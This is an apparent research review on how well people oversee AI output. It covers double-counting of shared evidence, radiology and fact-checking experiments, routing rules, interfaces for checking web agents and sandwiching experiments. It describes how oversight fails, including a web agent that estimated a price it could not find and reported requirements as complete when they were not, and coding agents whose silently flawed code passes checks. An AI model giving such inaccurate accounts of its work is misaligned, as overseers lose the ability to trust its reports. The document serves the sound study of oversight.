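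Then an AI reviewer reports that the change looks sound. If the AI has only read the same log, its report adds no new evidence, and the probability that the change is sound is still 80%. But an overseer who treats the report as separate confirmation multiplies the odds by four again, reaches 16:1, or 94%, and approves the change. Their expected loss rises from 0.8 to 1.8, although both they and the AI read the log correctly. If the AI had relied on a separate, equally informative test, 94% would have been correct.

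Agreement between an overseer and an AI is weaker evidence than it looks when both have used the same material. Overseers often can't tell whether this has happened, because a verdict alone doesn't show what it was based on.

### How much overlap is too much?

To see when this does serious damage, Amin and colleagues model knowledge as a pool of small, independent clues about an unknown number. The person and the AI each see some of the clues. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

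The model measures each source of knowledge by its precision, which is higher when estimates based on it have less random error. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior, τ_H that of the person's clues and τ_A that of the AI's, and let T be the sum of all three. Under the quadratic rule, the expected losses are:

- Person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- Assisted person who neglects the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

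The first term in the last line is the loss there would be if the signals really were independent. The second is the loss added by the overlap, which includes the effects of both the redundancy of the AI's clues and the double-counting.

The effect of assistance depends on how many of the AI's clues are redundant. If fewer than half are, assistance always improves the person's judgments. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes them worse, and only a stronger one helps. With high overlap, the assisted person is never the best of the three options. The boundary between moderate and high overlap is 75% if the prior is as precise as the person's clues. The table gives an example of each case under that assumption and lists the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

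| Overlap | Person alone is best | Assisted person is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | Below 1.71 | Above 1.71 |
| 60% | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

In every row, an ideal overseer would do at least as well as the better of the other two options. The failures here all come from the same mistake.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. That seems too strong even within the model. The AI can use only the clues it has access to, and if using all of them still leaves it below the threshold in the last column, the assisted person may continue to outperform the AI alone.

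The exact boundaries also depend on the strong assumptions that all errors follow a bell curve and that people know exactly how precise each source is, so their only mistake is to ignore the overlap. Another assumption is that overlap stays about the same as AI improves, because each new model draws its clues at random from the same pool. Amin and colleagues note that overlap could change if the AI gained access to new kinds of data or if people shifted their attention to different evidence. For example, it would fall if an overseer stopped checking what the AI checks well and looked elsewhere.

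### Radiologists with an accurate AI

The best evidence that experts make this mistake comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first version 2023). They had 227 professional radiologists read X-rays from a set of 324 past cases. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had seen only the X-rays. For each possible finding, the radiologists stated a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

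The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgment would have been more accurate than 86% of them. The radiologists did respond to the AI, as the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. Yet their average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

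Benefits and harms cancelled out in the average. Predictions improved radiologists' judgments when the AI was confident that a problem was absent, but worsened them when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been uncertain and harmed those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated that, on a scale where 1 is the right weight, the radiologists gave their own judgment a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

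Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself. Someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough ends up between their original belief and the ideal one, so any resulting change in their decision is an improvement. Neglecting shared evidence, however, can move people in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist estimates a 60% chance after studying the X-ray, and the AI estimates 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent source will raise their estimate, because 30% is above the base rate. But if the AI usually gives a higher figure for such X-rays when the patient has the condition, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate.

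The results fit this account. In 22.5% of readings, neglecting the shared evidence would push a radiologist the wrong way, and the AI's help increased the average error by 0.042. In 25.1%, it would push them the right way without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.095. In the other 52.4%, it would push them the right way but could overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by how common they were, these effects almost exactly cancel.

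One weakness is that nobody knew the true diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with the average opinion of five chest specialists, so a radiologist would count as mistaken if the AI led them to a correct diagnosis that the panel disagreed with. The pattern held under several other versions of the standard, including one restricted to cases where the panel's verdict was clear.

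The main measure is also absolute error, which can be lower for an exaggerated probability than for an accurate one. If the real chance is 20%, a radiologist who moves from 0% to 20% raises their expected error from 0.20 to 0.32. The AI could therefore have seemed to make confident radiologists worse when it had only made their estimates more realistic. This probably isn't the main explanation, because treatment decisions showed the same pattern, and so did the probabilities after the researchers corrected them for poor calibration.

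Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should handle each case for one type of finding, assuming a radiologist's time costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs much more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to radiologists with AI help.

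### When distrust is useful

The radiologists made two mistakes that partly offset each other. In the test-log example, an overseer who counts the log twice but gives the AI's report only a quarter of its apparent weight reaches 85% instead of 94%, and correctly blocks the change. If the AI had run a separate test, the evidence would support 94%, but an overseer with the same distrust would still stop at 85% and block a change they should have approved.

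*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds trust to the model by Amin and colleagues and applies it to yes-or-no decisions. If someone trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap between its evidence and their own, a more capable AI can reduce their accuracy once the overlap exceeds 50%. That threshold rises to 87.5% for someone who gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight. Teaching people to trust an accurate AI more could therefore make their decisions worse, unless they also learn to recognize shared evidence.

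Kong and colleagues then estimated both mistakes from ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Giving it the right weight would have added about 2.6 points for those with GPT-4o and almost nothing for those with Llama.

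The overlap in these data was small, so the estimate of how well people allowed for it is imprecise. ChatBench is good evidence that people can underuse a language model and still benefit from it, but weak evidence about double-counting. The radiology result may not carry over to language models, as Agarwal and colleagues caution. Their AI gave only probabilities, while a language model can list the evidence it used. An overseer who knows what that evidence was is more likely to notice that they have already counted it.

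## Which kinds of AI help improve people's checking of AI output?

Jain and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI assistant's evidence as well as its verdict makes people better at checking facts. They compared no help with nine ways of presenting an AI's findings. They also asked which cases people should see.

### Giving people only the cases the AI is unsure about

The 1,918 sentences in the study came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict, and this confidence tracked its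 accuracy fairly well.

Since the AI was more accurate overall than individual raters (87.7% against 75.1%), Jain and colleagues accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of human raters for the rest. Human raters decided 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. This 10.8-point improvement on 15% of the sentences raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

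Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, so the measured gain is probably a little too high, as they acknowledge. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the basic finding doesn't depend on this one choice.

Whether it holds for other tasks is much less clear. Jain also led a 2026 follow-up by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which used 1,886 questions from nine sources. They covered expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the humans were more than 420 people recruited online. This time the researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and measured accuracy on the other 60%. (They left out one source because the AI got nearly all of it right.)

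On the 952 test questions, the human majority was right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9%, and the best routing rule 69.3%. The rule's 0.4-point gain over the AI amounts to about four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so its results can't distinguish a tiny benefit from none.

Routing questions to people or the AI based on the AI's confidence could improve accuracy only slightly, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Routing captured about a twentieth of that potential gain. The AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and on the deception questions its confidence was no better than chance at telling them apart. This is a problem for oversight, since deception is where it would be most useful to know when to call a person. People did slightly better than the AI on one of the three deception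 datasets (83.3% against 81.7%), but a rule based on confidence could not exploit this.

The follow-up's participants were members of the public, some of whom faced graduate-level science questions, so it isn't a fair test of expert overseers. But it does show that the result on Gemini's sentences depended on an AI whose confidence was lower when it was more likely to be wrong.

### Evidence or a verdict?

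An assistant can still help people with the difficult cases they are given. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, and eight saw different selections from the AI's search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

The table shows how often individual raters in five of the groups were right about the 280 difficult sentences.

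| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

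(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row.)

Showing raters selected quotes helped them when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but made raters much worse when it was wrong. These two effects nearly cancelled out.

Whether verdicts or quotes help more depends on how often the AI is right. If people always reacted as they did here, verdicts would be better than quotes once the AI was right on more than about 74% of cases. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the difficult sentences, so routing had created conditions that favored quotes. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller forms of help did better than quotes on sentences where the AI was more confident, but the AI alone did better still on those sentences.

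The evidence that quotes are the best kind of help is weaker than the table suggests. Quotes were the only form of help that clearly beat no help (p = 0.023), but that result would not pass a strict correction for nine comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. Quotes clearly beat only two of the other eight forms of help. The evidence that verdicts with reasoning do harm is stronger, with p below 0.001 on the sentences the AI got wrong. Every form of help made raters slower.

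Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 questions the AI was unsure about, this raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so the assisted humans were ahead by less than one question.

People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but that doesn't follow from these figures. Accuracy didn't fall on the questions the AI got wrong, and even an ideal overseer would gain most from advice when it is right. Their better evidence for overreliance is that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

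In another method, the AI broke questions into smaller ones and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. This improved results by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on web searches, but it scored 0% on all three deception datasets. When given a conversation in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously while discussing gardening, the model wrote sub-questions about gardening and asked nobody about the suspicious behaviour. Accuracy also fell by 41.7 points on a set of difficult science questions, though that figure comes from about a dozen questions.

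Verdicts can help when people can check them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for courts that review debt claims when the defendant hasn't responded. The assistant recommends a verdict on whether a case meets each of seven legal requirements and highlights the supporting passages in the original filings, which average about 55 pages. In a randomized experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster.

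The students were checking court papers, not AI output, but the result is relevant because they saw recommendations and evidence together and still improved. One likely reason is that the file contained the answer. A highlighted passage could settle whether a document stated the date of the last payment, whereas a web quote often can't settle whether a factual claim is true. Errors fell most, by up to 62%, on requirements that called for a long search. Since the experiment compared having both recommendations and highlighted passages with having no help, it's hard to say what the recommendations added.

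The average also gives all seven requirements equal weight. Missing that a debt is too old to sue over can cost someone their wages, while a badly documented address usually means the creditor has to amend the paperwork. A court would want to know which of these mistakes the assistant prevented.

### The same help after practice

Jain and colleagues reached their highest accuracy by combining routing with quotes. They repeated the quotes condition with 264 people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences, and the whole system was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences.

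Jain and colleagues compare this with the 89.3% that routing achieved with unaided raters, and the difference is statistically significant. But the unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, and the new round was open to everyone who had already taken part. The assisted raters therefore had more practice, which the researchers acknowledge may partly explain their accuracy.

A later round suggests that practice explains a good deal of the apparent two-point gain from quotes. By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing with unaided majority votes reached 90.3%, even though each sentence got fewer ratings than before, so about half of the gain also appeared without quotes. Routing with quotes reached 90.5%, practically the same as without them.

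Seeing the AI's full output (its quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence) made individual raters less accurate on the difficult sentences. They were right 70.0% of the time with it and 74.1% of the time without help (p = 0.004).

A plausible explanation is that practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotes added little, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. The people who kept coming back may also have been keener or more able than those who didn't, so selection could explain some of the apparent effect of practice. People could also join more than one condition in the last round, which makes the comparison between conditions less reliable than in the ten-group experiment.

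A bonus for accuracy had less effect than practice. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Quotes no longer significantly helped raters who could earn the bonus, and verdicts with reasoning misled them as before.

A company that tests an assistant on new raters should repeat the test if it keeps those raters for a year. It should also retest the unaided group, or it would credit the assistant with whatever the raters had learned.

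### Choosing what to automate and what to show

There are far too many combinations of routing and assistance to test each one. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a way to predict which will work best from a single experiment. (Agarwal and Moehring also ran the radiology experiment.)

Suppose an AI states the probability x that a statement is true, and that its probabilities are calibrated. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of such statements that people judge correctly after seeing x. Then:

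- If V(x) is lower than the AI's own accuracy, the AI should decide alone.
- If V(x) is higher, a person should decide.

An ideal person could simply follow the AI, so automation is useful in this model only because real people sometimes do worse.

The shape of V also determines how much of the AI's confidence to reveal. Suppose the AI gives half of a batch of statements a 40% chance of being true and the other half 60%. The designer can show people the exact figures or tell them only that each statement has a 50% chance. Exact figures give an accuracy halfway between V(0.4) and V(0.6), while the vague message gives V(0.5). If V is convex (bowl-shaped), exact figures are at least as good. If V isn't convex, perhaps because people stop making an effort when the AI sounds sure, the vague message can be better.

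All this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The assumption can fail if the person and the AI use the same evidence, as the radiologists and their AI did. In this experiment the overlap was small. Once the researchers accounted for whether statements were true, the correlation between human and AI judgments was 0.20 or less.

To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each one. The participants could search the web and the AI could not. The estimates at three points on the curve show the pattern:

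| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the probability are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The curve was also roughly convex. The best policy was therefore to let the AI judge the statements it was sure about and give people the rest, with the AI's exact probability.

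The researchers then tested this policy and four others on about 2,000 new participants:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show people the AI's probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, give people no prediction on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
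| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without AI predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were good, and they were made in advance, which is rare in this field. They were furthest off for people without AI predictions, who did better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people.

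The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, so people contributed something. But once routing was in place, showing them the AI's predictions added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The researchers estimated that an ideal combination of the AI's probabilities and the participants' answers would have scored 75.3%. The best policy was already close to that, so combining the same two judgments better would have gained almost nothing.

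When people made every decision, they lost accuracy mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists' main problem, by contrast, was how much weight they gave the AI. Training these fact-checkers to trust the AI more would therefore do little to improve their accuracy.

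Because V describes the people, the researchers could also estimate what would happen with a better AI. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and web access, the AI alone would score 86.4%. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but would improve on the AI alone by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people made every decision after seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

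Even the 0.4 points may make people look better than they were. The researchers examined 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### Routing when one mistake is worse than the other

Both fact-checking studies treat passing a false sentence and rejecting a true one as equally bad. If one is worse than the other, higher accuracy may not mean better oversight. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI alone made about 236 mistakes and the best combined system made about 167. Suppose passing a false sentence loses 10 points and rejecting a true one loses 1. If the AI's mistakes were split evenly between the two kinds, it would lose 1,298 points. If the combined system passed 130 false sentences and its other mistakes were rejections of true ones, it would lose 1,337 points, which is worse despite 69 fewer mistakes.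 There is no sign that this happened, but we can't rule it out from the accuracy figures.

To judge the groups by payoffs, we would need to know how many mistakes of each kind each group made, and how bad each kind is for whoever relies on the ratings. It would also help to have the raters' own probabilities. Jain and colleagues asked the raters to rate their confidence on a four-point scale but didn't use the answers.

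The routing rule would also need to change, and the code-review example shows by how much. Suppose an AI states the probability x that a change is flawed, and a reviewer who decides from their own reading misses 40% of flawed changes and blocks 20% of sound ones. As before, the reviewer's reading is independent of the AI's evidence, given whether the change is flawed.

| Losses | Expected loss if the AI decides | Expected loss if the reviewer decides | Reviewer should decide when x is |
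|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | x or 1 − x, whichever is smaller | 0.4x + 0.2(1 − x) | 25% to 67% |
| Ten to one | 10x or 1 − x, whichever is smaller | 4x + 0.2(1 − x) | 3% to 17% |

The changes that should go to the reviewer when the losses are equal don't overlap with those that should go at ten to one. If wrongly approving a change is as bad as wrongly blocking one, the reviewer should get the changes the AI is most unsure about. If wrongly approving is ten times worse, those changes should be blocked without review, and the reviewer should look at ones the AI thinks are probably fine.

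Under the 62% rule, people checked sentences that the AI considered about as likely to be accurate as not. If passing a false sentence were ten times as bad as rejecting a true one, and the raters were like this reviewer, they should instead have checked sentences that the AI called accurate with about 83% to 97% confidence. This could mean much more work for people, because the AI was highly confident about most of the sentences. The best kind of help might also change, because the AI would usually be right about these sentences, and verdicts work better in that case.

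Agarwal and colleagues designed their method to allow payoffs other than accuracy. Their V can measure any payoff that depends only on the probability people see, so one could replace accuracy with a loss that counts one kind of error ten times as heavily as the other, then solve the problem again. Their participants also stated probabilities and earned bonuses under a proper scoring rule, so the existing answers can be rescored.

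### Checking what an agent did

Someone overseeing an AI agent may have to check dozens of actions, whereas a fact-checker judges one sentence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's actions, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and keeps a record of its steps, with screenshots.

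In the first study, participants had the agent do several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist that listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to the tasks. But the participants' explanations also suggest that the format mattered. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process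 looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but obscures the step that went wrong.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the agent's full record and linked each requirement to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old, a difference of two judgments out of 48. Participants who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. With so few people, the true effects on both accuracy and speed could be zero.

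Accuracy improved with the new interface, but the published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the old interface and the new one. The whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. If accepting a wrong answer were ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the total loss would fall only from 112 to 110.

People also became more confident in their mistakes. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence when accepting a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8. With the old interface, they had been less sure when accepting wrong answers than when accepting right ones (3.6 against 5.0), so a manager could have sent low-confidence approvals for a second check. With the new interface, the difference disappeared (4.8 against 4.7).

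One cause may be the green ticks beside requirements marked as complete. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported completing still got a tick. Anyone who treated the tick as a separate check was counting the same claim twice.

Programmers have a similar problem with code that appears to work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

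If correct code and silently flawed code both pass a check, the check can't help anyone tell them apart, however reassuring it looks. AI help that produced a visible failure, for example by adding a new test of what the user asked for, would give overseers a signal they seem able to use.

It may also be easier to protect people from an agent's mistakes than to make them better at correcting those mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on whether they could correct them.

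## Do assisted overseers beat simple deference to the AI?

When an AI is a better judge than a person, its help can easily improve the person's judgments. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%. If they copy the AI's answer in a random half of cases, their accuracy rises to 70%. An experiment would show a gain of ten percentage points, even though the person can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones and would have done better to copy every answer.

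It also matters whether assisted people beat deference, which means accepting the AI's answer in every case. When the AI is the better judge, this is the same as the better-of-two baseline. Deference takes no time, so an overseer who spends twenty minutes on a case and only matches it has wasted that time.

In many oversight experiments, the AI that assists the overseer also produced the answer under review. Deferring to it then means approving every answer, as would happen with no overseer. If assisted overseers do no better than that, their review isn't improving the decisions.

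### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. The second comparison varied a lot with the kind of experiment:

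| Experiments | Human and AI together, compared with the better of the two (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| AI better than the human | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Human better than the AI | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

Overseers usually choose between set options, and the AI is increasingly the better judge, so the negative rows are the relevant ones. Including the AI's explanation or stated confidence made no detectable difference.

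Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. In two of them, the AI was right 73% of the time. On hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by deferring to it. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

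Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems examined. Someone better than the AI can mostly ignore it and lose little, while someone worse has to defer to it most of the time just to match it. This can't explain the bird result, because reaching 90% required picking the right cases in which to follow the AI.

The gain over unaided people is probably overstated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured experiments showing it. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone. The experiments are also old by the standards of this field. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

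Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that this measure can understate the value of a person who prevents rare but very serious errors.

### People who answered what they knew

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an influential early experiment in which assisted people beat the AI. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The experiment used a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers out of the model, and the researchers check those answers against the experts'.

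Participants chatted with an Anthropic model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialist subjects. Others came from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question.

| Share of answers that were right | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
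| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Assisted people beat even the best version of deference by about ten points on both tasks, but the figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each task for scoring too high without help (84% and 89%) to represent people who lack the necessary knowledge. They acknowledge that this made it harder to see cases where the model failed to help. Unlike real overseers, participants also saw the correct answer after each question, although their accuracy barely rose as they went along.

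Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues later went through the transcripts, they found that participants had sent fewer messages on exam questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). The gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model (3.6 against 5.8). Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

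The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because difficult questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could have produced the whole gain. With four options per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will be right about 57% of the time, as these participants were without help. If they instead defer on the other 57% of questions to a model that is right 57.2% of the time, they will be right on 75.6%. The actual figure was 75.4%. (The match is partly luck, since the model may well do worse than usual on questions that people can't answer.)

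This strategy is a good way to combine two sources of knowledge, and it beat deference. Its weakness is that it never requires anyone to evaluate an answer they couldn't have produced themselves. As models learn more, there will be fewer questions that the person can answer and the model can't, so the advantage will shrink.

The story questions are harder to explain this way. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation about them and whether the answer was right, and the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%. Participants said they had asked the model for quotes and searched the story for them. This is a real way to check the model, but it requires a text that contains the answer.

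### A model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then designed two experiments in which people would rarely know the answers. Both used questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

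Participants with assistance were 71% accurate, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. The shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The assistance did pass the usual test of raising accuracy, which was 55% without it.

The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 judgments, and participants got 72 of those right. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they got about 473 of the other 576 right. So they corrected 72 of the model's mistakes but turned about 103 of its right answers into wrong ones, which left them less accurate than the model.

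Even the 72 corrections overstate participants' skill at catching errors. In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had got the question wrong beforehand, so participants may have just agreed with it. In 40, participants found contradictions in the model's replies, pieced together the right answer from them, or both. The rest were mostly mistakes or luck.

Whether these people did worse than they would have by deferring to the model also depends on the stakes. Suppose they use each judgment to decide whether to accept the model's answer, and rejecting a correct answer carries a loss of 1.

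| Loss for accepting a wrong answer | Accept everything | Participants | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 223 | 576 |
| 3 | 576 | 463 | 576 |
| 10 | 1,920 | 1,303 | 576 |

The participants do better than both fixed policies if accepting a wrong answer is between about 1.4 and 3.9 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Above that range, rejecting all the model's answers would be better. Nobody told the participants to treat one mistake as worse than the other, so the table may understate how well they could do.

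### Accuracy and Brier scores disagree

People who read arguments for both sides were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison. Over all questions, the arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy. The group that read them did come closer to the model's accuracy, which is what simple deference would achieve, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

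The Brier score, which measures the squared error of stated probabilities, favours the other group:

| | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without arguments | 69% | 0.329 |
| Participants with arguments | 73% | 0.376 |
| Always stating 75% for the model's answer | 75% | 0.375 |

To compare these scores with deference, we need to know which form of the Brier score Recchia and colleagues used. They don't state it, but it is almost certainly Brier's original form. The shorter form counts only one of the two answers and so gives half the original score. If they had used it, both groups would have done worse than somebody who said 50% every time, who would score 0.25. With about 70% of their answers right, that could happen only if they were more confident when wrong than when right. It also wouldn't fit their final probabilities, which put about 75% on the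 correct answer when averaged in log-odds.

Under that form, someone who always states 75% for the model's answer scores 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. The group without arguments did clearly better than this, even though it was less accurate than the model, while the group with arguments did no better. The first group's 0.046 advantage over the fixed 75% forecast is probably not luck, because it is as large as the statistically significant difference between the two groups, and comparing a group with a fixed number involves less uncertainty than comparing two groups.

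So the people without arguments knew something about when the model was wrong. Someone who is right 69% of the time and equally confident in every answer can't score below 0.43, so to reach 0.329 these people must have been more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, which can't be seen from their yes-or-no answers. An organisation that used their probabilities, for example to choose which answers to check again, might have done better than by deferring to the AI.

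Recchia and colleagues think the group without arguments scored better because it trusted the model more and the model was usually right. This seems plausible, since reading a case for each side would make people less sure of the model's answer, which improves their scores on the quarter of questions it gets wrong but slightly worsens them on the rest. If so, the Brier result might reverse with a model that was wrong more often.

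### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about twenty minutes researching it online without other AI systems. Half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

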